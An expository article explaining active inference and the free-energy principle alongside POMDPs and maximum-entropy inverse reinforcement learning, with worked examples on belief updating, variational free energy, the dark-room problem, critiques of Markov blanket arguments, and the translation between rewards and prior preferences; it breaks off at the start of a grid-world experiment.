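# Active inference and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

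## Agents, beliefs and rewards: the background

Active inference and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are two mathematical accounts of goal-directed behaviour. Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and choose actions so as to keep their observations unsurprising. It represents an agent's goals as prior beliefs about what the agent will observe. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a method for an outside observer to infer the reward (a numerical score of outcomes) that best explains a record of behaviour, while assuming as little as possible beyond that record.

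The subject joins two questions. How should an agent with goals act when it cannot see everything that bears on them? How can an observer infer an agent's goals from its actions? The second question depends on the first. A man who walks to a window may want to get light, get air, or check whether it is raining, and an observer cannot tell which from the walk alone. With a theory of how goals and beliefs lead to actions, the observer can at least ask which goals would have made the walk likely. Active inference and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are both formulated in terms of decision processes, and both use a few formulas from probability theory.

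### When the agent can see the state

Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents learn from reward what to do. An agent is whatever makes the decisions, and its environment is everything else. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so a robot's motors and an animal's muscles usually fall outside the agent.

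Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some *state* s, the agent takes an *action* a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The agent also receives a *reward*, a single number that scores how good the immediate result was. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a *Markov decision process* by four ingredients:

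- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in s;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking a in s.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, what happens next does not depend on earlier states and actions. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that matters for the future.

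One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Searching finds more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery, which leaves the robot with worse choices later. An agent that considered only the next reward would not take this into account.

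For that reason the agent's aim is a sum of rewards over time, usually a discounted one: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this sum equals the total reward to expect if the whole process stopped with probability 1 − γ after every step. The *value* of an action then combines what it brings now with what it makes possible later:

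Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), with V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Q already accounts for future rewards, so an agent that knows Q can take the action with the highest value in its current state without looking ahead.

### When the state is hidden

The can-collecting robot can read its own battery, but many agents can't observe the state directly. A doctor, for example, sees symptoms and not the disease. A *partially observable Markov decision process* covers such cases by adding to the four ingredients a set of possible *observations* and the probability p(o | s, a) of each observation o, given the action a and the resulting state s. The state is now called a *hidden state*, because the agent has to infer it from observations that may be misleading.

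In a small invented example, a hidden state is either L or R with equal probability. An agent can look at the WINDOW or the LAMP, and each look yields one of two observations, light or dark. The window shows light with probability 0.9 if the state is L and 0.1 if it is R. The lamp shows light with probability 0.7 in either state. Looking does not change the state. Active inference represents preferences as a probability distribution over observations. This agent prefers light to dark, with P̃(light) = 0.8 and P̃(dark) = 0.2.

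The agent's *belief* is the probability it gives to each hidden state, here 0.5 for L and 0.5 for R before it looks. Bayes' rule gives the belief it ought to hold afterwards:

p(s | o) = p(o | s) p(s) / p(o).

The new probability of a state is its old probability multiplied by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all the states add up to one. Suppose the agent looks at the window and sees light. For L the product is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and for R it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. These add up to 0.5, which is p(o), the probability of seeing light at the window. Dividing the product for L by p(o) gives 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, so the belief in L rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the window had been dark, the belief in L would have dropped to 0.1. At the lamp, the same calculation gives 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5, so the belief does not change.

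| | WINDOW | LAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of light if the state is L | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability of light if the state is R | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Probability of light before looking | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Belief in L after seeing light | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Belief in L after seeing dark | 0.1 | 0.5 |

An agent might care about seeing light or about learning about the state. The lamp gives it a better chance of seeing light, but only the window lets it learn about the state. For an agent that cares only about reward, the value of that knowledge depends on what happens next. If the episode ends after one look, the agent can't use the knowledge and does better at the lamp.

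The agent gets the probabilities it needs for Bayes' rule from its *generative model*, a probability model of how hidden states arise, change with actions and produce observations. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) writes this model as three tables, which give the starting probabilities of the states, the effects of actions on states, and the probability of each observation in each state. In this version, observations depend only on the state. The window-and-lamp example still fits if the state includes the direction in which the agent is looking. The agent's model can be wrong about the world, so *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) uses a separate term, the generative process, for how the environment actually works. In the window-and-lamp example, the model and the process match.

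Where actions do change the state, the agent has to predict before it corrects. If b(s) is its belief before acting, then after action a and observation o its new belief is

b′(s′) = p(o | s′, a) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / p(o | b, a).

The sum over the old states s is the probability the agent would give to s′ from knowing the action alone. The factor in front weights this by the likelihood of the observation, and the denominator again rescales the result. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look exactly alike. A robot starts on one of those three, with equal probability. It moves east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.10,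 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot has seen nothing distinctive, but not seeing the goal after either move has made it fairly sure that it is at the far end.

Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once an agent has correctly computed its belief, no further detail about past actions and observations would help it predict the state or earn more reward. The belief can therefore be treated as a fully visible state, whose expected reward is the average of R(s, a) over the possible states, weighted by the belief. This turns a problem with hidden states into an ordinary Markov decision process, called a *belief MDP*, but with a continuous range of beliefs in place of a short list of states.

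### Plans and policies

A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions, such as window, then lamp, then lamp again. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, π(a | s), or in each belief, π(a | b), if the state is hidden. Unlike a plan, a policy lets the agent's actions depend on what it learns along the way.

A well-known puzzle from Kaelbling and colleagues shows that the difference can be large. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door with probability 0.85. At even odds, opening a door has an expected reward of (10 − 100) / 2 = −45, so listening is far better. If only one decision remains, opening a door is better than listening only when the agent is more than 90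 per cent sure where the tiger is. Hearing the tiger once raises the agent's belief from 0.5 to only 0.85, but hearing it twice on the same side raises it to about 0.97.

When the game continues indefinitely and the tiger is placed afresh after each door is opened, the best policy for an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. No fixed plan can do this, because the number of times to listen depends on what the agent hears. If listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, the required lead grows from two to five.

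In this problem, the agent gives up some reward to listen because a better belief leads to better rewards later, so it needs no special bonus for curiosity. Kaelbling and colleagues don't formally distinguish acting to change the world from acting to find out about it, since every action does some of both.

The active inference literature uses "policy" differently from reinforcement learning, though not consistently. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, use it for a sequence of actions, as does *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), a policy is the probability of an action given the preceding state, much as in reinforcement learning. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, compares the two traditions directly and calls sequences of actions "plans" and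 rules for choosing actions "policies".

A policy over beliefs is hard for an observer to infer, because the observer can see the agent's actions but not its beliefs. For example, an agent might walk to the window because it already believes the state is L and expects light there, or because it doesn't know the state and wants to find out. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), subtitled "Inferring What You Think from How You Forage", studies agents with such policies.

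### Entropy, divergence and the softmax rule

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For a distribution p it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

the average of −ln p(x), a quantity that is small for probable outcomes and large for improbable ones. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. The agent's belief before it looks, 0.5 and 0.5, has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69. After it sees light at the window its belief is 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy has fallen to about 0.33. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one bit is 0.69 nats.)

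The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q(x) ln (q(x) / p(x)).

KL divergence is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. If q is the agent's belief after seeing light and p is its belief before, the divergence is 0.9 ln (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 ln (0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.37, which can be read as how much the agent has learned from looking. Swapping the two beliefs gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although people often call it one.

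The *softmax rule* turns scores into probabilities of choice. If action a has value Q(a), an agent that follows the rule picks it with probability

π(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′ and β is the *precision*. With two actions worth 1 and 0, and a precision of 1, the agent takes the better one with probability 0.73. Raising the precision to 5 makes that 0.99, and at zero precision the agent picks at random. Only differences in value count, since adding the same amount to every Q leaves all the probabilities as they were.

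A strict maximiser always takes the better action, however small its advantage. Under softmax, the agent chooses the worse action less often as the gap in value grows, so an observer who counts choices can learn something about how much better one action is, as well as which one the agent favours. The notation can be confusing across the two literatures, because *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* writes the precision as γ, which Kaelbling and colleagues use for the discount factor.

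## How the free-energy principle leads to surprise-minimising agents

In active inference, an agent has to keep its *surprise* low. Surprise is −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model assigns to an observation o. An observation with probability 1 has surprise 0, one with probability 0.5 has surprise 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has surprise 4.6. This requirement comes from the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain and later extended to anything that persists.

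### Persistence and surprise

An organism can survive in only a few of the conditions it might meet. Lundh (2026), reviewing the textbook *Active Inference* by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, repeats their example of a fish, which has to stay in water. A fish spends nearly all its life in water, so being on land has a very low probability and therefore a very high surprise. A fish that was often on land would not live long. Any organism that survives therefore has low surprise on average, whatever mechanism keeps it low.

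The fish has no such record, so it can't look up how surprising its situation is. Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006) therefore used a substitute, *free energy*, which is never smaller than surprise. A system can lower its free energy through action, by changing how it samples its environment, or through perception, by changing the expectations that its internal state encodes.

Friston later rebuilt the argument on physics, at length in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) and more briefly in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022). Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, go through the main steps. They start with the state x of a whole system, an organism and its surroundings together. It changes according to

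dx/dt = f(x) + ω,

where f is the systematic part of the motion and ω is random noise. They then assume a *steady state*: the system keeps moving, but the probability p(x) of finding it in any given state no longer changes. Under that assumption the systematic part takes the form

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(x), with ℑ(x) = −ln p(x).

ℑ(x) is the surprise of the state x, and ∇ℑ points in the direction in which surprise rises fastest. Γ measures the strength of the noise. The term −Γ∇ℑ pushes the system towards less surprising states. The other term, Q∇ℑ, called *solenoidal flow*, moves it among equally surprising states, as in a repeating cycle.

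Body temperature shows why such an equation should hold. Random events keep pushing it away from 37 degrees. If nearly all readings still lie close to 37, something must on average be pushing the temperature back, or the readings would spread out. The equation describes only this push back, so it holds equally for a marble rolling about in a shaken bowl. The principle is therefore an "as if" description: a system that keeps to a limited set of states moves as if it were minimising surprise.

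### Markov blankets

An agent needs a boundary. In statistics, a *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that makes two other sets of variables independent of each other once its values are known. Friston, Da Costa and Parr use it to define what a thing is. They divide the states of the whole system into internal states μ, external states η and blanket states b, such that

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

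Given the blanket states, the external states provide no further information about the internal states. The blanket consists of *sensory states* and *active states*. External states influence the sensory states but do not directly influence the active states. Internal states influence the active states but do not directly influence the sensory states. Friston, Da Costa and Parr treat a bacterium's cell membrane as sensory and the protein filaments beneath it as active. For an animal, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) gives the sensory surfaces and the organs of movement as the corresponding parts.

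With this division in place, the motion of the internal and active states depends only on the internal and blanket states, and it still tends towards lower surprise. Internal states have no direct contact with external states, but they correlate with them through the blanket. Each blanket state has a corresponding average internal state and a corresponding probability distribution over external states. Friston, Da Costa and Parr pair the two, so that each average internal state stands for a distribution over external states. They read that distribution as a belief, and the movement of the internal states as the updating of that belief. This result, the *free energy lemma*, supports their claim that any thing in such a steady state "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference".

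In the lemma, p describes how often the system is in each state, whereas in an agent's generative model, p is the agent's own estimate of how its observations arise. The free-energy principle treats these as two views of one distribution, and much of the dispute about the principle is over whether this is justified.

Active inference starts from the second of them. A modeller writes a generative model for an agent and computes how the agent would form beliefs and act. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its agent updates its beliefs by minimising free energy and chooses actions using a related score, expected free energy. Friston, Da Costa and Parr call the principle on its own "just a theoretical exercise", and find it more interesting in practice once somebody specifies a model.

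### Deriving variational free energy

An agent that wants to know how surprising an observation is has to compute p(o), which means adding up p(o | s) p(s) over every possible hidden state s. In the window-and-lamp example the sum has two terms. If the hidden state consisted of twenty yes-or-no features, it would have more than a million. The agent therefore works with a provisional belief q(s) about the hidden state, and scores that belief by its *variational free energy*:

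F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)].

Here p(o, s) is the joint probability of the observation and the state, which the generative model supplies as p(o | s) p(s). By the rules of probability it also equals p(s | o) p(o). Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s | o)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o).

The first sum is the KL divergence between the agent's belief and the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would give. In the second sum, ln p(o) is the same for every state and the probabilities q(s) add up to one, so the sum is simply ln p(o). As Sajid and colleagues show in the same way,

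F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o).

Free energy, F, is the error of the belief, measured as a KL divergence, plus the surprise of the observation. A KL divergence is never negative, so F is never below surprise, and it equals surprise when the belief is exactly right.

Suppose the agent looks at the window and sees light. This had probability 0.5, so the surprise is 0.693. The joint probabilities are 0.45 for L and 0.05 for R. If the agent leaves its belief at 0.5, its free energy is 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.45) + 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.05) = 1.204. If it moves its belief in L to 0.9, as Bayes' rule requires, its free energy falls to 0.693.

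| Belief in L after seeing light | Error of the belief (KL) | Surprise | Free energy F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| 0.7 | 0.154 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 0.693 | 0.764 |

An agent that adjusted its belief step by step, lowering F each time, would stop at 0.9. This is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives, but the agent would reach it without computing p(o).

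*Active inference and artificial reasoning* also gives a second way to split the same quantity:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s).

The first term, *complexity*, measures how far the agent has moved from the belief it held before looking. The second, *accuracy*, measures how well the new belief accounts for the observation. F rises again at 0.99 because complexity increases by more than accuracy does. A belief of 0.99 accounts for the light better than 0.9 does, which raises accuracy from −0.325 to −0.127, but it is much further from the starting belief, which raises complexity from 0.368 to 0.637.

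### Changing the belief or changing the observation

Surprise stays at 0.693 in every row of the table because the agent has already seen the light, and revising its beliefs now doesn't change how probable that observation was beforehand. Perception can lower free energy only until it equals surprise. To lower surprise itself, the agent has to act so that it observes something else.

At the lamp, the model gives light a probability of 0.7. Seeing light there has a surprise of 0.357 and seeing dark has 1.204, so the average is 0.611. The average at the window is 0.693. An agent that cared only about making its observations predictable would choose the lamp even if it disliked light, because nothing in the calculation so far represents what the agent wants.

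### The dark room

An agent that minimises surprise should prefer an unlit, silent, empty room, where every observation is the same as the last, but real animals explore and play. *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents a debate over this objection as a conversation. Thornton, an information theorist, presses the objection, Friston defends the free-energy principle, and Clark, a philosopher, takes a position between them.

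Friston replies that the objection confuses the entropy of the sensations, H(s), with their average surprise under the agent's model m, which he writes as H(s | m). The entropy depends only on how varied the sensations are, and a dark room reduces it to zero. Surprise is relative to the agent's expectations, so an agent that expects a rich and changing world will find a dark room very surprising and will leave. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) gives the same answer and calls the problem a misapprehension.

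The relation between the two quantities is a standard identity:

average surprise = entropy of the observations + KL[actual observations ‖ expected observations].

Suppose the window-and-lamp agent can also face a boarded-up corner that is always dark, so the entropy of its observations there is zero. If the agent expects the corner to be dark, the KL term is also zero, and the corner is the best option. Now suppose surprise is measured against the agent's preference distribution, which gives light a probability of 0.8 and dark 0.2. Each dark observation in the corner then has a surprise of 1.61, all from the KL term. Average surprise is 0.92 at the window and 0.64 at the lamp, so the corner is now the worst option.

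The reply therefore works only if the model contains an expectation of light that doesn't come from an accurate forecast of what the agent will see in the corner. Friston argues that evolution supplies such expectations, and points out that a dark room is unsurprising to animals that evolved to live in caves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of these innate expectations. Lundh also relies on this point when he answers the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's recent restatement of the objection by saying that human models include a preference for light. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* combines such preferences with expected free energy, which gives the agent another reason to leave, since there is little to learn in the dark.

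The agent must also not revise these expectations to fit whatever it experiences. If it did so during a week in the corner, it would come to expect darkness, and its surprise would vanish. Some active inference agents face this risk. Sajid and colleagues describe agents that learn their preferences from the outcomes they obtain, and note that such an agent can settle into a niche that looks poor in terms of reward.

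Some expectations in the model have to function as goals. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the theory makes little sense without an independent source of goals or desires, because otherwise it would be a miraculous coincidence that people mostly expect things that are good for them. Friston can answer that natural selection explains why they do. This is plausible for hunger and thirst, but it means that the content of the goals comes from something other than surprise minimisation within the agent's lifetime.

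A later reply, *Controlled optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020), is weaker. According to *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024), it answered a 2020 version of the problem by proposing that agents leave the dark room because they optimistically believe there is information and utility outside. But a cave animal that seeks out the dark would be just as optimistic on this account, so calling agents optimistic adds nothing to the statement that different agents have different models.

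### Does the reply make the principle empty?

Thornton turns this into a dilemma. If agents have no substantive model and respond only to raw sensory data, the principle falsely predicts that they will sit in dark rooms. If agents may have any model at all, the principle avoids this prediction but seems true by definition.

Thornton illustrates the second half with four imaginary camera robots at a football match. All four minimise surprise and receive an image with a pink blob in one corner. The first calculates probabilities from light and three-dimensional shapes, finds the blob slightly odd, and crashes into a barrier while trying to see it more sharply. The second calculates them from the statistics of the image itself, finds nothing unusual and does nothing. The third expects textured surfaces and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football,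 recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. As long as nobody fixes how an agent assigns probabilities, almost any behaviour reduces surprise for some agent.

Friston answers that the models compete. In a given environment only one has the lowest average free energy, and evolution or a robot designer would select it. Clark accepts that selection narrows the choice, but he doubts that it leaves only one model. Many species share a woodland, each adapted in its own way, and he does not see what it would mean for one of them to be optimal. He also thinks that many features of human minds may reflect historical accident, in which case the principle would not account for them even if it were true.

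Friston partly accepts the charge of tautology. He agrees that "agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently" is a truism, like the statement that organisms with adaptive fitness survive. But he maintains that free energy adds an explanation of how agents achieve low surprise: they must carry out some kind of perceptual inference. He also compares the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which does not by itself give the path of any planet.

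The principle of least action gives a planet's path only after a physicist has specified the forces. Similarly, surprise minimisation predicts behaviour only after someone has specified the agent's model and the expectations that serve as its goals. An experiment can therefore show that a particular active inference model is wrong about a particular animal, but Thornton is right that the principle alone excludes hardly any behaviour. *The Problems with Prediction* describes a trade-off in which widening the theory's scope provides more ways to answer the dark-room problem but makes it harder to tell whether the theory still has empirical content.

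An observer who assumes only that an agent minimises surprise cannot infer anything about its preferences from its behaviour, because any behaviour would be unsurprising under some set of expectations. The observer has to restrict the possible models first.

### Disputes over the mathematics

Friston's claim that lasting systems must perform inference depends on the free energy lemma. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) goes through the lemma's derivation step by step and finds several faults.

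Biehl and colleagues first showed that papers on the principle use different definitions of a Markov blanket. Some require that internal and external states do not act on each other directly, while others require that they are statistically independent given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy each definition without the other. For example, internal and external states can both carry traces of a past event that the blanket no longer shows, and they will then be correlated even though neither acts on the other directly.

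The original lemma requires a belief that depends only on the internal states, with the internal and active states moving in ways that lower its free energy. Biehl and colleagues' second result is a proof by counterexample that such a belief need not exist, even in systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket. The lemma would hold if the belief could also depend on the blanket states, but only trivially, because one could then define the belief as the exact posterior.

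They also found a gap between the lemma and its interpretation. The original argument inferred that belief and posterior are equal from the fact that the KL divergence between them has zero gradient. But the divergence can be constant without being zero, and belief and posterior are equal only when it is zero.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that some of these observations were correct but that none invalidated the principle. They said the principle applies only where a blanket arises from sparse coupling, meaning that no state is influenced by all the others, and admitted that the early papers had left this assumption implicit. They agreed that the divergence between belief and posterior can be arbitrarily large, and interpreted this as the difference between exact and approximate inference.

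This reply protects the principle by narrowing it from a claim about everything that persists to a claim about systems with a particular pattern of coupling. The concession about divergence is also more damaging than Friston and his co-authors suggest. If a belief can be arbitrarily far from the correct one, we learn very little about how well a system's internal states track the world by describing it as performing approximate inference.

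In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examined how common systems that meet the argument's conditions are, using simple linear systems in which they could check every assumption. They found that the blanket condition and the restrictions on solenoidal flow both held only in a narrow range of cases, which required a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have. They also objected that the argument equates the motion of a system's average state with the average of its motions, although the two generally differ. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel accepted the results as accurate but denied that they undermine the principle.

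*One person's modus ponens* (2022) gives a different answer to the worry about rarity. It responds to Raja and colleagues, who argue that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket and so fall outside the principle. The comment agrees that systems without a blanket would fall outside it, but disputes that these systems lack one. It cites work on "soft" blankets, which let some influence through, and on a blanket index that is zero for a perfect seal. The probability of finding a soft blanket approaches one as systems grow larger. However, the original derivation assumes a perfect seal, so defenders would still have to show how much leakage it can tolerate.

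A Markov blanket began as a tool for analysing statistical models. It is a feature of the model, and its location depends on which variables the modeller includes. The literature on the free-energy principle often treats it as a physical boundary between an organism and the world. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics of the statistical tool does not establish facts about physical boundaries. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) agrees that moving from one interpretation to the other is dangerous, but defends a continuum between them instead of a sharp division. The objection survives this answer, because defenders must still show where a given blanket lies on the continuum.

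*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by a mathematician who had studied with Friston, aims to give the free-energy principle a rigorous foundation. It describes the principle as a physicist's intuition that did not yet have one when the author encountered it.

### What would survive if the principle failed

If the critics are right that lasting systems need not behave as if they were performing inference, the derivation of variational free energy would still hold. It uses only the rules of probability and applies to any generative model and any belief. Statisticians use the same bound for purposes unrelated to organisms. The idea that perception is a search for the belief with the lowest F would also remain a hypothesis about brains that experiments could test.

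The test results of agents built by active inference researchers do not depend on whether the free-energy principle is true. Biehl and colleagues state that their criticisms apply to papers that try to prove that free-energy-minimising agents must arise, not to work that assumes from the outset that an agent minimises free energy. How well the assumed agents perform can be tested separately. Millidge built several with deep neural networks and compared them with standard reinforcement learning methods. On a pole-balancing task, his agent learned more slowly than one standard method at first but later overtook it. It did better throughout on a task called Acrobot, but a standard method clearly beat it on a simulated moon landing.

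If the free-energy principle held in its strong form, goals would have to be expectations, because a persisting system's characteristic states are the ones its model makes probable. Without the strong form, writing goals as prior beliefs is a modelling choice that needs its own justification over giving the agent a reward function. Expected free energy, the rule by which the agent scores future actions, has even weaker support, because the derivation above covers only observations the agent has already made and does not automatically extend to future ones.

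## Preferences written as prior beliefs

Active inference represents a goal as a probability by giving the agent a model in which the observations it wants are the probable ones. Suppose an animal's model gives a very high probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees, and a cold wind makes its temperature drop. The animal could reduce its surprise at the lower readings by revising the model so that it expects to be cold. If its original expectation is too firm to revise, it has to act instead, so it finds shelter and its temperature returns to 37. An expectation therefore functions as a goal when an agent holds it fixed and acts to fulfil it.

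### Control without reward

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, set out to show that such expectations could replace reward altogether. One of their simulated agents expected to move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never exactly repeats. Nothing in its environment moved that way, and without action the agent would have come to rest. The path brought the agent no benefit, and it followed the path only because it expected to. It held this expectation with extreme confidence, so it pushed itself back onto the path whenever its sensed motion differed from its expected motion, and it stayed there even when outside forces disturbed it.

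Friston and colleagues then tried the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which a car must park high on a slope that its engine is too weak to climb directly. The car must first back up the opposite hill to gain momentum. They wrote the goal as a *desired density*, a probability distribution with most of its weight on the parking place. They built a training environment with extra forces acting on the car, and tuned these forces until the car's long-run distribution of positions and speeds came as close as possible to the desired density. The agent spent 16 trials in this environment without being able to act, while random pushes knocked the car away from the parking place and the forces brought it back. It learned to expect this motion. When they removed the extra forces and let the agent act, it backed up the hill, gathered speed and parked, even in a simulated wind.

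Friston and colleagues conclude that rewards "are just sensory states that are visited frequently". The agent's computations include no reward, but the researchers had already solved the control problem when they tuned the forces, and the agent learned their solution while those forces moved it. It would therefore be unfair to compare its 16 trials with the number that a reinforcement learner needs to discover the manoeuvre itself.

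*What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) extends the idea to decision processes with discrete states and time steps, in two versions. In one, a designer sets the agent's prior beliefs about how states follow one another to match the transitions that the best policy would produce. The agent acts to observe what it most expects, so it behaves as the best policy would. Prior beliefs can therefore reproduce any optimal policy, but the designer needs to know the policy beforehand.

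The other version requires only a prior belief about the final state. The agent treats its own future actions as hidden states and infers which actions would take it from its present state to the expected final one. This version of the mountain-car problem had 1,024 combinations of position and velocity and five levels of acceleration. The prior belief was that the car would end up at the parking place with zero velocity. The agent does the planning itself, and the prior has the same role as a reward for the final state.

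Friston and colleagues argue that the usual notion of value is circular because it defines optimal behaviour as whatever maximises value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They say prior beliefs avoid this circularity because learning and natural selection can shape them. But both can also shape a reward function, so this argument does not favour priors over rewards.

They also claim that priors can express goals that a value function cannot, such as the cyclical movements of walking and writing. An agent that always moves towards states of higher value can't keep going round a cycle, because at some point it would have to move to a state of lower value. This argument applies to a controller that climbs a value function of states. A reward that depends on actions as well as states, like the R(s, a) of an ordinary Markov decision process, could be positive for every step around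 the cycle.

### Translating between rewards and preferences

Given a reward r(o) for each observation, the *preference distribution* is

P̃(o) = exp(r(o)) / Σ exp(r(o′)),

where the sum runs over all possible observations o′. In the other direction,

r(o) = ln P̃(o) + c,

where c can be any constant. This is the softmax rule again, applied to observations instead of actions, and Sajid and colleagues describe preferences in the same way.

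The window-and-lamp agent prefers light to dark, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their logarithms are −0.22 and −1.61, so light is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 more than dark. Rewards of 1.39 for light and 0 for dark convert back to the same probabilities. Their exponentials are 4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2.

| Reward for light | Reward for dark | P̃(light) | P̃(dark) |
|---|---|---|---|
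| 1.39 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 11.39 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2.77 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Adding 10 to both rewards multiplies both exponentials by the same number, which cancels in the division. Doubling the rewards squares the ratio between the preferences, from 4:1 to 16:1. An agent that only maximises reward would make the same choices after the doubling, but an active inference agent may choose differently, because it weighs its preferences against the information it expects to gain, and stronger preferences reduce the relative influence of that information.

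The translation also restricts how a modeller can write a prohibition. An observation with a preferred probability of zero has a reward of minus infinity, so any chance of it would outweigh everything else. Modellers usually give unwanted outcomes a very small probability instead.

Sajid and colleagues accept that reward functions and log preferences can be read as each other, but they argue that agents use them differently. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an agent that matches a distribution tries to obtain each outcome as often as its preferences specify. For example, an agent whose preferences give light a probability of 80 per cent might choose between a steady lamp that always shows light and a flickering one that shows it 80 per cent of the time. A maximiser would choose the steady lamp. But the KL divergence from the preferences is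 0.22 nats for the steady lamp and zero for the flickering one, so an agent that cared only about matching would choose the flickering lamp, even though the steady one gives more light. Active inference agents don't always behave like this, because they also avoid plans that lead to noisy observations.

Another difference, according to Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, is that each environment in reinforcement learning supplies its own reward signal, whereas an active inference agent takes its preferences with it into any environment. This depends partly on where one draws the agent's boundary, since Sutton and Barto count even an animal's muscles as part of its environment. In practice, the difference is often absent. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, large-scale active inference agents commonly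 receive the environment's reward as an observation and prefer high values of it.

### Preferring observations, states or a sequence of states

The window-and-lamp agent prefers an observation, which gives it a reason to look at the lamp. Suppose it preferred the hidden state L instead, with P̃(L) = 0.8. Looking does not change the state, so the agent predicts L with probability 0.5 wherever it looks. This preference therefore gives it no reason to choose one place over the other.

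When actions change the state, the two kinds of preference can lead to different behaviour. A patient who prefers to feel well may be content with a painkiller, while a patient who prefers to be well will want the disease treated, even if they cannot check directly whether the treatment has worked. The distinction disappears if the agent can see the state.

Preferences can also vary over time. A traveller might prefer to be on the platform at nine and on the train at ten. A modeller can represent this with a separate preference distribution for each future step.

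### Soft, hard and shaped goals

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* reports an experiment on how the form of an agent's preferences affects its behaviour. Simulated agents had to cross a three-by-three grid of tiles from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. They could see which tile they were on but had to learn where their actions took them. Each episode allowed four moves, each chosen from four actions, so there were 256 possible plans. Only six reach the goal, one for each order of two moves down and two moves right.

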